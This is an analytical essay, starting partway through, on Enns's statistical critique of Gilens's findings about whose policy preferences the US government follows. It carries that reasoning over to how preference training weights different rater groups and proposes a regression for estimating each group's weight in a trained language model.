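| 0 for the poor, 0.33 for the affluent | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 0.33 for the poor, 0 for the affluent | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

The three rows describe very different governments, but the estimates are practically the same. A group that the simulated government ignores still has a slope of about 0.3, close to what a group with all the influence would have.

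This follows from the formula for the omitted group. Each extra point of support among the poor goes with about one more point among the affluent, both among policies the affluent favour more than the poor do and among policies they favour less. Both repairs use the variation within these two sets, where $b$ is close to 1. When $b$ is 1, the slope is $w + (1-w)$, which equals 1 whatever the weight. The repaired slope therefore measures how strongly the outcome follows both groups together, and it contains almost no information about each group's share of that influence.

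So neither Gilens's 0.02 nor the 0.33 that replaced it is evidence of whether the poor had any influence. Enns concludes that no one can use the policies with a preference gap in these data to assess responsiveness to separate income, gender or party groups.

### The preference gap as a predictor

Some researchers keep all the policies and enter the preference gap itself as a predictor, treating its coefficient as the difference in responsiveness between the groups. Enns's objection is algebraic. With $A$ for support among the poor and $B$ for support among the affluent, the model is

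$$M = \alpha + \beta\,(B - A) + e = \alpha + \beta B - \beta A + e$$

Regressing policy on the gap between two groups' preferences forces the groups to have equal and opposite slopes, so the model cannot represent a government that responds to both. In Gilens's data, the coefficient on the gap is 2.70. When Enns entered the two groups separately but required opposite slopes, he got 2.70 for the affluent and −2.70 for the poor, with an identical fit. An analyst could therefore find a statistically significant 2.70 without testing whether policy moved against the poor.

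The objection is a little too sweeping, however. Call the true slopes $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$. In a linear regression, the coefficient on the gap works out as

$$\frac{\beta_B - \beta_A}{2} + \frac{\beta_A + \beta_B}{2} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(B) - \mathrm{Var}(A)}{\mathrm{Var}(B-A)}$$

If both groups' support varies equally, the second term vanishes and leaves half the true difference in slopes, which has the right sign. But when the groups mostly agree, the gap between them varies little, so the denominator is small and even a slight difference between the groups' variances can make the second term outweigh the first. In Enns's simulations with equal slopes of 2.43, the coefficient should have been zero, but it averaged −0.94. It was statistically significant in 31 percent of the datasets, and in those an analyst would have reported a difference that didn't exist. When Enns made the slope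 for the affluent larger by 0.61, the estimates did not centre on 0.61 either.

Other researchers enter the gap together with one group's own support. Bartels has recommended this, because the two predictors are only weakly correlated: −0.29 for the middle's support and the gap between affluent and middle. But this model is the ordinary joint regression in another form:

$$\beta_A A + \beta_B B = (\beta_A + \beta_B)\,A + \beta_B\,(B - A)$$

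With $A$ now standing for the middle, Enns's joint regression gives slopes of −2.77 for the middle and 5.17 for the affluent. The rewritten version gives 2.40 for the middle's support and 5.17 for the gap, with exactly the same fit. The 2.40 is the sum of the two original slopes, though a reader could easily take it as proof that policy responds to the middle class. The rewritten version still implies the implausible slope of −2.77 for the middle. Enns's own group-intercept model is nearly the same but includes only the direction of the gap, so its 0.33 for the poor is also close to a sum of two groups' slopes.

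### Corrections for shared measurement error

Gilens's joint regression on all 1,779 policies also estimated that the affluent had far more influence than anyone else. That result depends on his correction for shared measurement error, which he estimated from differently worded questions about the same policy.

Enns argues that this correction removes too much. Rich and poor people may really change their minds together between two polls, for example after the same news. Different wordings can also describe different policies. One pair of questions in Gilens's data covered making privacy violations a criminal offence and passing laws that could put companies out of business for such violations. Support for the harsher policy was 13 to 16 points lower in all three income groups, which looks like a sensible response to a different proposal.

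Enns adds that with only 161 sets of questions, chance differences between samples must matter too. In his simulations, sampling error typically amounted to about a fifth of what Gilens had counted as shared error, and to more than three-quarters in some datasets. Enns takes this as another reason to think the correction is too large. But independent sampling errors should lower the estimate about as often as they raise it, so they make the correction uncertain without biasing it.

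The results depend heavily on the size of the correction. Enns reran the regression with 3,744 combinations of smaller corrections. In 12 percent of them, the poor or the middle had a clearly positive slope. The figure rises to 56 percent if we include combinations in which a group had a clearly negative slope, which Gilens himself considers implausible. The other 44 percent don't contradict Gilens, and nobody knows which combinations are realistic.

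Changing the kind of correction matters more. Using Gilens's estimates of random error instead of shared error changes the slopes to 0.30 for the poor, 0.05 for the middle and −0.25 for the affluent, nearly the reverse of his result. Gilens and Page's model includes average citizens, the affluent and interest groups. Applying both corrections to it gives slopes of −10.02 for average citizens and 11.14 for the affluent. The slope for interest groups stays between 0.45 and 0.55 because their positions differ enough from the public's to separate the two.

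### Is the group intercept an advantage?

Gelman accepted the statistical argument but asked how much it changes the political conclusion. Enns himself reports that proposals are more likely to become law when the affluent favour them more than other groups do. Gelman said this "sounds pretty close to the general understanding" of Gilens's work. He also thought people had always understood headlines about politicians listening to the rich as relative claims, and doubted that most readers took them to mean that everyone else had no influence.

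Enns answered that much of the coverage does take the claim literally, and that this matters because citizens who believe it have little reason to participate. He also denied that the group intercept is clearly an advantage. In the 1980s, 17 percent of the affluent supported cutting $700 million from Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, and 17 percent supported a larger defence budget. Among the poor, 6 percent supported the Medicare cut and 30 percent supported the defence increase. Only the Medicare cut had more support among the affluent than among the poor, so the model gives it the better chance of passing. Enns questions how that can be an advantage for affluent people, since 83 percent of them didn't support the cut.

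Among the more popular proposals, ending a tax penalty on married couples and helping students who couldn't afford college each had the support of 81 percent of the affluent. Among the poor, 94 percent supported the college aid and 52 percent supported ending the tax penalty, yet the model gives the college aid a lower chance of adoption. Another commenter on Gelman's post replied that this pattern is exactly what an advantage looks like.

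Both examples hold support among the affluent constant and vary only support among the poor. In each, the policy that more poor people want is less likely to pass. Enns is right that this doesn't bring policy closer to what the affluent want, but it offers little reassurance about the poor's influence. When support among the poor is held constant instead, policies that more of the affluent want are more likely to pass, as one would expect if the affluent had influence.

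Whether equal slopes mean equal influence depends on what produces the intercept. In Enns's simulation, the intercept directly affects whether a policy is adopted. If support among the affluent moves from just below that of the poor to just above it, the log-odds of adoption rise by about 1.18. Raising their support from 20 to 80 percent without crossing the poor's level adds only 0.45. The simulated affluent therefore have far more influence than the poor, even though the two groups' slopes are equal. The simulated government can be called equally responsive to both groups only if one ignores the intercept.

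Enns sets Gelman's reading aside because he finds it "absolutely implausible" that real policymakers act on the difference between two groups' support. He told Gelman that they don't have such data and would more sensibly look for policies with broad appeal. If he is right, something else must favour the same proposals as the affluent do. The political scientist Robert Erikson suggested in 2015 that proposals popular with poorer people face a more difficult political environment, which could include interest groups, the very rich and politicians' own views. On that account, the affluent benefit from coincidental agreement, and the intercept would remain even if they changed their minds. Gilens's data fit this account about as well as they fit the one in which the affluent have influence. Gelman's reading therefore remains possible, but the claim that most Americans have no influence has lost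 its main support.

The same problem arises with language models, because a base model may already lean towards the answers men prefer. If fine-tuning then weighted women's and men's judgments equally, the group intercept could still favour men.

Enns thanks Gilens and other colleagues on the journal's page for commenting on the article before publication. The page has reactions from readers but no reply from Gilens, Page or Mathisen.

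### Missing actors and missing proposals

Page and Gilens suspected that much of the influence they had found really belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires. Enns tested whether people at the 90th income percentile could stand for the very rich. A survey of wealthy households around Chicago, with a median wealth of $7.5 million, allowed him to compare their views with the general public's on 66 policy questions. The correlation was 0.67. In Gilens's data, the affluent and the middle correlate at 0.94. If the public's views stand for the middle's, these two figures limit how closely the affluent can resemble the very rich:

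$$r_{\max} = 0.94 \times 0.67 + \sqrt{(1-0.94^2)(1-0.67^2)} \approx 0.88$$

The affluent must therefore resemble the middle class more than they resemble the very rich. Enns reached the same conclusion after trying to simulate the opposite and finding it mathematically impossible. The calculation combines two surveys with different questions, so the limit is approximate. It also does not rule out Page and Gilens's suspicion. The middle class's preferences correlate with those of the very rich at 0.67. If the affluent's preferences correlate with them at, say, 0.80, a government that followed only the very rich would seem to follow the affluent more than the middle class.

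Politicians are another missing group. Terry Bouricius, a political theorist who commented on the journal's page, points out that nearly all members of Congress are in the top tenth of incomes. They may share the preferences of the affluent without responding to anybody. Gelman also noticed that the political differences between Republican and Democratic states matched the views of their richer voters more closely than those of their poorer voters. Richer voters' opinions would therefore predict how a state's politicians behave even if the politicians paid those voters no special attention.

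Income may also stand in for other traits. *No, capitalist liberal democracies*, a blog overview of this research, cites work by Schakel and colleagues in which education had more effect than income on how well policy represented people. The largest gaps were on social and cultural questions such as immigration, rather than economic policy.

Politics shapes the list of policies, since pollsters mostly ask about proposals that someone is already discussing. One reader of Gelman's post suggested that no proposal gets that far without support from some faction of the richest 1 percent. If so, their greatest influence would be keeping proposals off the list, and no regression on the remaining policies could detect it. Whoever chooses the prompts for a study of a language model similarly shapes the result, because the study can't detect a group's influence on questions that were left out.

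### What Enns recommends instead

Enns advises researchers not to use preference gaps as predictors, and not to restrict their data to cases where groups' preferences differ unless they can show that Simpson's paradox isn't producing the result. He also advises them to report how much their estimates depend on corrections for measurement error. He thinks the most anyone can do with Gilens's data is study the public as a whole and compare it with organised interests, whose positions are nearly uncorrelated with public opinion.

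Gilens had recorded the positions of 43 interest groups on the 1,779 policies. Enns scaled all the predictors from 0 to 1 and found slopes of 3.11 for the general public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups such as unions. The difference between the public and business could be due to chance. Enns told Gelman that this was strong evidence of responsiveness to the general public. The slopes do suggest that policy follows something widely shared in public opinion, beyond what interest groups want. But the public's views correlate at 0.95 with those of the affluent and at 0.95 with those of the poor, so the public's slope would be large whichever of the two the government followed.

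Enns recommends other kinds of evidence for finding out whose preferences matter. Researchers can survey a specific group directly, such as small-business owners, or link campaign donations to what legislators then do. They can also run audit studies, sending legislators' offices requests that differ only in who appears to be asking. Because the researcher decides who asks, these studies can compare how offices treat each group even when the groups tend to want the same things. Audits and field experiments can usually test only small acts, such as answering a letter, not whether a bill becomes law. For larger decisions, Enns suggests case studies, which can also follow proposals that never reached a poll or a vote.

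## What preference training should do with a split among raters, in theory

Preference training follows a known formula, so anyone with the ratings, the base model and the developer's settings can work out what the trained model should do on a contested item and how much each group's judgments should count. Nobody knows the formula by which Congress turns opinions into laws, which is partly why Gilens and Enns could interpret the same data so differently. Some weighting of raters is unavoidable in preference training because, as Coyne points out, combining ratings into one reward already weights the people who gave them.

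### One score for two groups

Suppose raters compare two answers to a prompt. Group A supplies 60 percent of the ratings and prefers answer 1 with probability 0.9. Group B supplies the other 40 percent and prefers answer 1 with probability 0.2. The pooled share for answer 1 is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62$$

and a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula gives answer 1 a lead of $\ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49$.

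A reward model trained on group A alone would give answer 1 a lead of 2.20, and one trained on group B alone would put it 1.39 behind. The average of those two leads, weighted 60 to 40, is 0.76. The pooled model's lead is only 0.49 because pooling averages the probabilities before converting them to a score, and the conversion magnifies differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. If group A instead preferred answer 1 with probability 0.99, the weighted average would rise from 0.76 to 2.20, but the pooled lead would rise only from 0.49 to 0.73.

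*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) proves a general version of this. It assumes that each rater's preferences are a weighted sum of the answers' features and that the differences between compared answers follow a normal distribution. The pooled fit is then proportional to an average of the raters' preferences, weighted by the average variance of each rater's choices. The variance is 0.25 for a rater who is equally likely to choose either answer and about 0.01 for one who chooses the same answer 99 percent of the time, so raters with firm views count for less. In one example, 70 percent of users slightly prefer an option (a utility of 1 against 0) and 30 percent detest it. However much the 30 percent detest it, the pooled share in favour stays above 51 percent and the reward model ranks the option first.

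Aouad and colleagues call this a bias because they want the model to maximise average utility. Someone who thinks each rating should count as one vote would see nothing wrong, since every rating moves the pooled share by the same amount.

The pooled score also hides the split. In the example, neither group prefers answer 1 with probability 0.62. *PEBS* (2026) makes the same point about numerical ratings, where the pooled fit describes an average rater who matches no actual rater. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, note that a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the lead. A lead of 0.49 could come from two opposed groups or from raters who all mildly prefer answer 1. Researchers who want to know whose preferences a reward model follows therefore need each group's ratings as well as the model's scores.

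### How optimisation amplifies the split

Training can make the language model give answer 1 more often than the pooled 62 percent. Suppose the base model is equally likely to give either answer and the penalty $\tau$ on departing from it is 0.1. The odds formula for penalised training then puts the odds of answer 1 at $(0.62/0.38)^{10}$, or about 134 to 1, so the trained model gives answer 1 about 99 percent of the time. With $\tau = 1$, it would match the pooled 62 percent.

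Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which a model trained without any penalty gives the majority's answer every time, even if the majority is only 51 percent. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward, which the penalty counteracts but does not remove. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a term that rewards varied answers, so that the ideal solution gives each answer as often as the reward model's probabilities imply, which in the example means giving the majority's answer 62 percent of the time.

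The 99 percent figure assumes that the reward model is perfectly calibrated and that training reaches its optimum. Real reward models tend to overfit their comparisons, in which case dividing their scores by $\tau$ may partly correct the scale. Some developers also stop training early.

The assumption of an indifferent base model matters even more. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small open models, the base model usually gave one answer nearly all the probability. They suspect the cause is length, since the probability of a text shrinks with every added word. If the base model favoured answer 2 by 1,000 to 1, the training that produced 99 percent above would raise the probability of answer 1 to only 12 percent.

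These effects limit what a slope can reveal. Write $A_i$ and $B_i$ for the two groups' support for the first answer on item $i$, $w$ for group A's share of the ratings, and $M_i$ for how often the trained model gives that answer. With $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $m_i$ for the base model's rate,

$$\operatorname{logit}(M_i) = \operatorname{logit}(m_i) + \frac{1}{\tau}\operatorname{logit}(p_i), \qquad p_i = wA_i + (1-w)B_i$$

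A small increase in group A's support raises the model's log-odds at a rate of $w/[\tau p_i(1-p_i)]$, and a small increase in group B's support raises them at a rate of $(1-w)/[\tau p_i(1-p_i)]$. Outsiders rarely know $\tau$, but it cancels from the ratio of the two rates, which is $w/(1-w)$, or 1.5 in the example.

On the percentage scale, the slopes depend heavily on the pooled share. When the pool is evenly split and $\tau = 0.1$, one more point of support in group A raises the model's rate of giving answer 1 by about 6 points, and one more point in group B raises it by about 4. At a pooled share of 62 percent, the same changes add only 0.19 and 0.13 points, because the model already gives answer 1 nearly every time. An analyst who found such small slopes might wrongly conclude that neither group mattered.

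So the slopes show only the groups' relative weights at best. Even the ratio of the slopes is unreliable if the groups' support rises and falls together, as in Gilens's data, or if the analyst ignores a base model's bias towards one group's preferences.

### More than two answers

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, which is anything that affects a rating but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They prove that when there is hidden context, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the other answers in a comparison. If there are only two answers, the one that the pooled majority prefers therefore scores higher, but if there are three or more, the answer that the majority prefers from a pair may score lower.

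At the best-fitting scores, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, apart from a small adjustment that keeps the scores finite. Predicted wins rise with the score, so the answer with the most wins gets the highest score, regardless of which answers it beat.

Suppose group A, again with 60 percent of the ratings, ranks three answers 1, 2, 3, while group B ranks them 2, 3, 1.

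| Answer | Share preferring it in each comparison | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% against answer 2, 60% against answer 3 | 60% |
| 2 | 40% against answer 1, 100% against answer 3 | 70% |
| 3 | 40% against answer 1, 0% against answer 2 | 20% |

Sixty percent of ratings favour answer 1 over answer 2, but answer 2 scores about 0.3 higher. With $\tau = 0.1$ and a base model that is equally likely to give each answer, the trained model gives answer 2 about 95 percent of the time. If answer 3 is removed from the data, answer 1 scores higher than answer 2. So which group the model follows on answers 1 and 2 depends on what else the raters compared.

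Under Borda count, a group can also gain influence by misreporting its preferences. If group A's raters claimed to prefer answer 3 to answer 2, answer 2's average would fall to 40 percent and answer 1 would win. They would have to know how group B votes, which annotators seldom do.

The theorem assumes that raters compare every pair of answers equally often, that the data are unlimited, and that the reward model can assign any score to any answer. Real reward models generalise from one prompt to another, so the theorem is a guide to the direction of the effect rather than an exact prediction.

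Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the learned ranking matches average utility if raters' deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every answer and are independent across answers. Annotator groups will often violate this condition because they disagree about some answers and agree about others. In a hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot asks its mostly well-off users whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Most say no, so training removes information that a minority badly needs. A better fitting method would not always prevent this, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot always identify the ranking by average utility. They add that a model that gave extreme preferences their full weight could also be dangerous.

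### How much welfare pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, bound how much average utility can be lost. They define distortion as the highest average utility any permitted model could achieve divided by the trained model's average utility, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that users could end up with half the achievable average utility.

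Their users value each answer between 0 and 1 and choose answer $x$ over answer $y$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $u$ is the user's own utility. The number $\kappa$, the same for everyone, says how reliably choices follow utilities. The analysis takes one prompt at a time, draws users at random and lets the number of comparisons grow without limit. If each user supplies a single comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

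$$D(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

If users pick the worst possible answer over the best one time in a hundred, $\kappa$ is about 4.6 and $D$ is 2.34.

The proof uses a population in which about 10.5 percent of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.05. With $\kappa = 4.6$, every comparison splits evenly, so no number of single comparisons can distinguish the special answer from the others, even though its average utility is 0.105 and theirs is 0.045. A developer who recorded several choices from each user might identify the minority, but pooling discards the information about which choices came from the same user.

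Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound exactly. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons, without using scores. The guarantee holds no matter how far the developer lets the model move from the base model.

The usual pooled reward does worse, and direct preference optimisation is equivalent to it in this analysis. If the model can depart from the base model without limit, the pooled reward's distortion can reach roughly $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large, and never exceeds $D^2$, which is 5.5 at $\kappa = 4.6$. With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in $\kappa$. It has no upper bound if the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently.

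The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the base model produces. Raters mostly compare two answers, $a$ and $b$, with a third answer $c$ and hardly ever with each other. The reward model fits the comparisons with $c$ and gets the order of $a$ and $b$ wrong. The base model almost never produces $c$, so training has to choose between $a$ and $b$. Developers commonly draw the answers for comparison from the base model itself, which avoids this mismatch at least at the start. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be in that case. All these figures are worst cases for users and don't predict what pooling does to a typical population.

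These guarantees are also averages over the whole population. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) points out that the guarantee for Nash learning does not extend to subgroups, so a model can serve the population well on average while serving one subgroup badly.

### The weights each rule predicts

Developers can combine ratings in several ways, and each should produce a different pattern of weights. The table applies four rules to the two-answer example, with $\tau = 0.1$ and a base model that gives both answers equal probability. The majority-vote case assumes that three raters from group A and two from group B judge each item. The worst-off case assumes that the groups split in the same way on every prompt.

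| Rule | How often the model gives answer 1 | Weight of A relative to B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ratings | 99% | 1.5 to 1, the ratio of their ratings |
| Majority vote on each item, then training | Over 99% | 4.3 to 1 |
| Maximise the worst-off group's reward | 39 to 50%, depending on how the groups' scores are aligned | About 0.6 to 1 |
| A separate model for each group | Over 99% for A's members, under 1% for B's | Each group has all the weight in its own model |

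Under majority voting, a rating matters only if it changes the panel's choice. The panels in the example choose answer 1 in 82 percent of cases, compared with 62 percent of individual ratings. Group A's three raters usually agree, and when they do, they outvote group B's two. A rater from group A decides the result with probability 0.58, and a rater from group B with probability 0.20. Multiplying each probability by the number of raters in the group gives group A 4.3 times the weight of group B. If group A always voted as a bloc, group B's weight would be zero. With one rater per item, majority voting and pooling are the same.

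If the developer instead drew the panel at random from the whole pool, the chance of a majority would depend only on the pooled share, and the ratio would return to 1.5. The weights under majority voting therefore depend on how the developer assigns raters to items and on how many ratings each group supplies. Majority labels can also discard an answer that most raters accept. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 107 Malaysian prompts and found that at least two answers had majority support on 79 percent of them.

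There is still a theoretical case for following the majority. Aouad and colleagues show that if raters' utilities vary symmetrically around the average, the answer most raters choose also has the higher average utility. Their sign estimator fits the reward model to predict the majority's choice in as many comparisons as possible. In simulations with users modelled on real people, it cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 percent. But symmetry fails when a minority feels far more strongly than the majority, as in their example of the detested option.

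*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes the worst-off rule, which is based on the egalitarian principle from welfare economics. The developer estimates a reward for each group, $r_A$ and $r_B$, and maximises the lower of the two groups' average rewards, minus the usual penalty. The solution has the same form as in ordinary penalised training, with $\lambda r_A + (1-\lambda) r_B$ in place of the single reward. The weight $\lambda$ is the same on every prompt and takes the value that makes the two groups' average rewards equal. If one group would still be worse off with all the weight, it gets all the weight. The number of ratings a group supplied affects $\lambda$ only by making its reward estimate more precise. This rule also averages rewards instead of probabilities, so strong preferences count in full.

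Its difficulty is that Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so the developer has to decide how to line up the two groups' scores before saying which group is worse off. Setting each group's average score for the two answers to zero makes the model give answer 1 half the time, while setting each group's less preferred answer to zero lowers this to 39 percent. A group whose members disagree with each other raises another problem. No model can please them much on average, so the group may remain the worst off and keep most of the weight, even though it has no shared preference for the model to follow.

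Brodkey and colleagues measure each group against the best single mix of answers for that group, not against other groups, and let the model give different answers to users from different groups. For groups that do not overlap, this means training separately on each. When users belong to several groups, the algorithm still brings every group's distortion down to $D$ given enough data, and close to 1 if nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer that the model is allowed to give. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. The model must be told which groups a user belongs to, so a researcher who queried it without identifying a group would miss most of its behaviour.

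### Ratings count, not people

Pooled training does not track how many people belong to a group, so 30 prolific raters who supply 60 percent of the ratings have more weight than 300 occasional raters who supply the other 40 percent.

A group's weight on a prompt also depends on its share of the ratings for that prompt, rather than its share of the whole dataset. Suppose group B supplies 80 percent of the ratings on one prompt but only 40 percent overall. The pooled share for answer 1 on that prompt drops from 62 to 34 percent, and with $\tau = 0.1$ the model gives answer 1 about once in 760 tries. Many prompts receive only one rating, so the reward model generalises from similar prompts. If women rate most of the medical questions and men rate most of the jokes, women should have more weight on medicine and men on humour, even if each group supplies half the ratings overall. A single weight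 for the whole dataset would hide these differences.

Cleaning the data also changes the share of raters on each side of a split. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that, for 18.6 percent of prompts, removing the least consistent raters reverses the majority's judgment of whether content is harmful, although demographic traits do little to explain which raters are inconsistent.

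Careless rating reduces a group's influence even when nobody removes the group's ratings. If half of group B's ratings were coin flips, its measured support for answer 1 would rise from 20 to 35 percent, and the pooled share would rise from 62 to 68 percent. The group's recorded ratings would still have 40 percent of the weight, but its real preferences would have only half their previous effect.

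## How to estimate each group's weight in a trained model

The theory predicts each group's weight from the ratings and the developer's settings. An outsider who has only the finished model must estimate the weights from its answers. The proposed procedure below adapts Gilens's joint regression to that task. Researchers have used most of its parts, but to measure proximity rather than weight.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compares the opinions implied by a reward model's scores with those of each demographic group in turn. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023) tests whether a model's ratings are further from one group's ratings than from another's. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) has the closest published design. It regresses the distance between the model's rating and a person's rating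 on that person's traits, with a separate intercept for every text and every annotator so that a hard text or an unusual annotator is not mistaken for a group difference. These designs can show that a model's answers are closer to women's than to men's, but none of them puts both groups' support into one equation for the model's answers, so they cannot distinguish a group's influence from coincidental agreement.

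### The regression and its parts

The unit of analysis is an item with two candidate answers.

1. Collect prompts with two answers each, and decide at random which answer counts as the first.
2. Ask raters from both groups which answer is better, and compute the share of each group that favours the first.
3. Measure the log-odds that the trained model chooses the first answer, and do the same for the base model.
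4. Fit the regression below with all its predictors at once.
5. Divide each group's slope by the sum of the two slopes to get its weight.

$$\operatorname{logit}(M_i) = \alpha + \beta_A A_i + \beta_B B_i + \gamma \operatorname{logit}(m_i) + \lambda L_i + \omega O_i + e_i, \qquad \hat w = \frac{\beta_A}{\beta_A+\beta_B}$$

As before, $M_i$ and $m_i$ are how often the trained model and the base model choose the first answer to item $i$, and $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the two groups' support for it. $L_i$ is how much longer the first answer is than the second. $O_i$ indicates which answer the model saw first, if it saw both.

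The form comes from the theory of pooled training, in which the trained model's log-odds equal the base model's log-odds plus $\operatorname{logit}(p_i)/\tau$, where $p_i$ is the pooled share of ratings for the first answer. When $p$ is between about 20 and 80 percent, $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ is close to the straight line $4(p-0.5)$. The slopes should therefore be about $4w/\tau$ and $4(1-w)/\tau$, and the unknown $\tau$ cancels in the last step. Outside that range the line is too flat, and the analyst can fit $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ itself. The theory also implies that $\gamma$ is 1, so an estimate far from 1 suggests that the theory describes the model poorly.

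The analyst can get the log-odds in several ways. If the model's weights are public, the analyst can add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each answer, or show the model both answers labeled A and B and read off the probability of each letter. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) read the probabilities of five rating options this way from 23 open models. Using letters avoids the tiny probabilities of long texts, but it measures how a model judges answers, which may differ from what it writes. For a closed model, the analyst can ask the question many times and count how often the model chooses each answer. For a reward model, the outcome is the difference between the two answers' scores.

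The regression has to include the base model's leaning, because otherwise the estimated weight of any group that shares the leaning will absorb its effect. This applies to reward models too, even though their developers fit them only to people's choices. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that ten leading reward models differed systematically according to whether they were built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, favoured variants of "Freedom". The underlying language models had the same leanings before any reward training, and the leanings persisted when the team trained its own reward models on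 identical data.

The right base model is the one from just before preference training. Developers often publish only the raw model and the finished one, in which case the estimated weights reflect all the training in between, including imitation of example answers. Christian and colleagues also warn against comparing two models on answers that neither would give, because tiny probabilities can produce huge differences in logarithms. They weighted each difference by the answer's average probability under the two models. A simpler precaution is to use only answers that at least one of the models would plausibly give.

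The regression should include answer length because training on noisy ratings can make a model favour long answers whatever anyone prefers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models after swapping the winner and loser in a random share of comparisons. The correlation between scores and answer length was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with half the labels swapped, which left no information about preferences in them. If one group likes long answers and the regression omits length, this effect will inflate that group's slope. However, a model may also have learned a group's real taste for long answers, and controlling for length then removes some of that group's influence from the estimate, so it is safest to report the weights with and without length.

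Order affects people as well as models. Wu recalls an experiment in which shoppers chose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings over the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason. The remedy is to show raters and the model each pair in both orders. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which studies language models as judges, includes 4,608 preference judgments collected in both orders.

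Four invented items illustrate how the regression works. The last two columns give the change in log-odds from the base model to the trained one, with $\tau = 1$.

| Item | Men's support | Women's support | Change if only men's ratings count | Change if both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| 2 | 30% | 70% | −0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | 70% | 30% | +0.85 | 0 |
| 4 | 70% | 70% | +0.85 | +0.85 |

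If only men's ratings count, ten more points of support among men add 0.42 to the log-odds and ten more among women add nothing. If both groups count equally, ten more points from either group add 0.21. The regression recovers the true weights in both cases. It could not recover them in the earlier three-item example, where women's support was always exactly 15 points above men's. It would also fail on items 2 and 3 alone, because men's support there rises exactly as women's falls, so the items on which the groups agree are worth keeping.

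### What correlated preferences cost

Both groups must enter together because a group that enters alone takes credit for whatever it shares with the missing one. The cost is precision. Leaving aside the other predictors, the standard error of group A's slope is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\beta_A) = \frac{\sigma}{s_A\sqrt{n\,(1-\rho^2)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the unexplained part of the outcome, $s_A$ that of group A's support across items, $n$ the number of items, and $\rho$ the correlation between the groups' support. Correlation multiplies the standard error by $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The difference between the two slopes, which matters more for deciding whose judgments the model follows, suffers more: if both groups' support varies equally, its standard error grows by $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$.

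The last column below shows what these formulas give for a study of 400 items, assuming that each group has half the weight, that $\tau = 1$, that support has a standard deviation of 25 points, and that the unexplained part has a standard deviation of one unit of log-odds.

| Correlation between the groups | Standard error of one slope | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for a group's weight |
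|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 1 times | 43 to 57% |
| 0.60 | 1.25 times | 1.6 times | 39 to 61% |
| 0.84 | 1.8 times | 2.5 times | 33 to 67% |
| 0.94 | 2.9 times | 4.1 times | 22 to 78% |

The three positive correlations, all from Gilens's data, are between poor and affluent people in the disagreement subset, between the same two groups on all policies, and between middle-income and affluent people. Enns reports a correlation of 0.93 between women and men, so they are no easier to separate. With a correlation of 0.94, a researcher would need about 6,700 items to match the precision of 400 items on which the groups' preferences were uncorrelated.

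### Choosing items that separate the groups

A researcher studying a language model can write new prompts, pair different answers, and keep the items that best separate the groups, whereas political scientists can only use the policies that pollsters asked about.

One way to lower the correlation between women's and men's support is to sort candidate items into five bands by each group's support and keep the same number from each of the 25 combinations, which brings the correlation close to zero. The hardest combinations to fill are those where one group loves an answer the other dislikes. The researcher may have to write answers for these, like the two jokes Meaney and colleagues used to illustrate the difference between women and men. Lowering the correlation only partway, from 0.94 to 0.60, still reduces the number of items needed by a factor of almost seven.

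Choosing items by the groups' support does not bias the joint regression if the equation is right and the support figures are accurate. A bad choice of items mostly loses information. The separate regressions on Gilens's disagreement subset gave false results because each left out the other group's support and whatever produced the group intercept.

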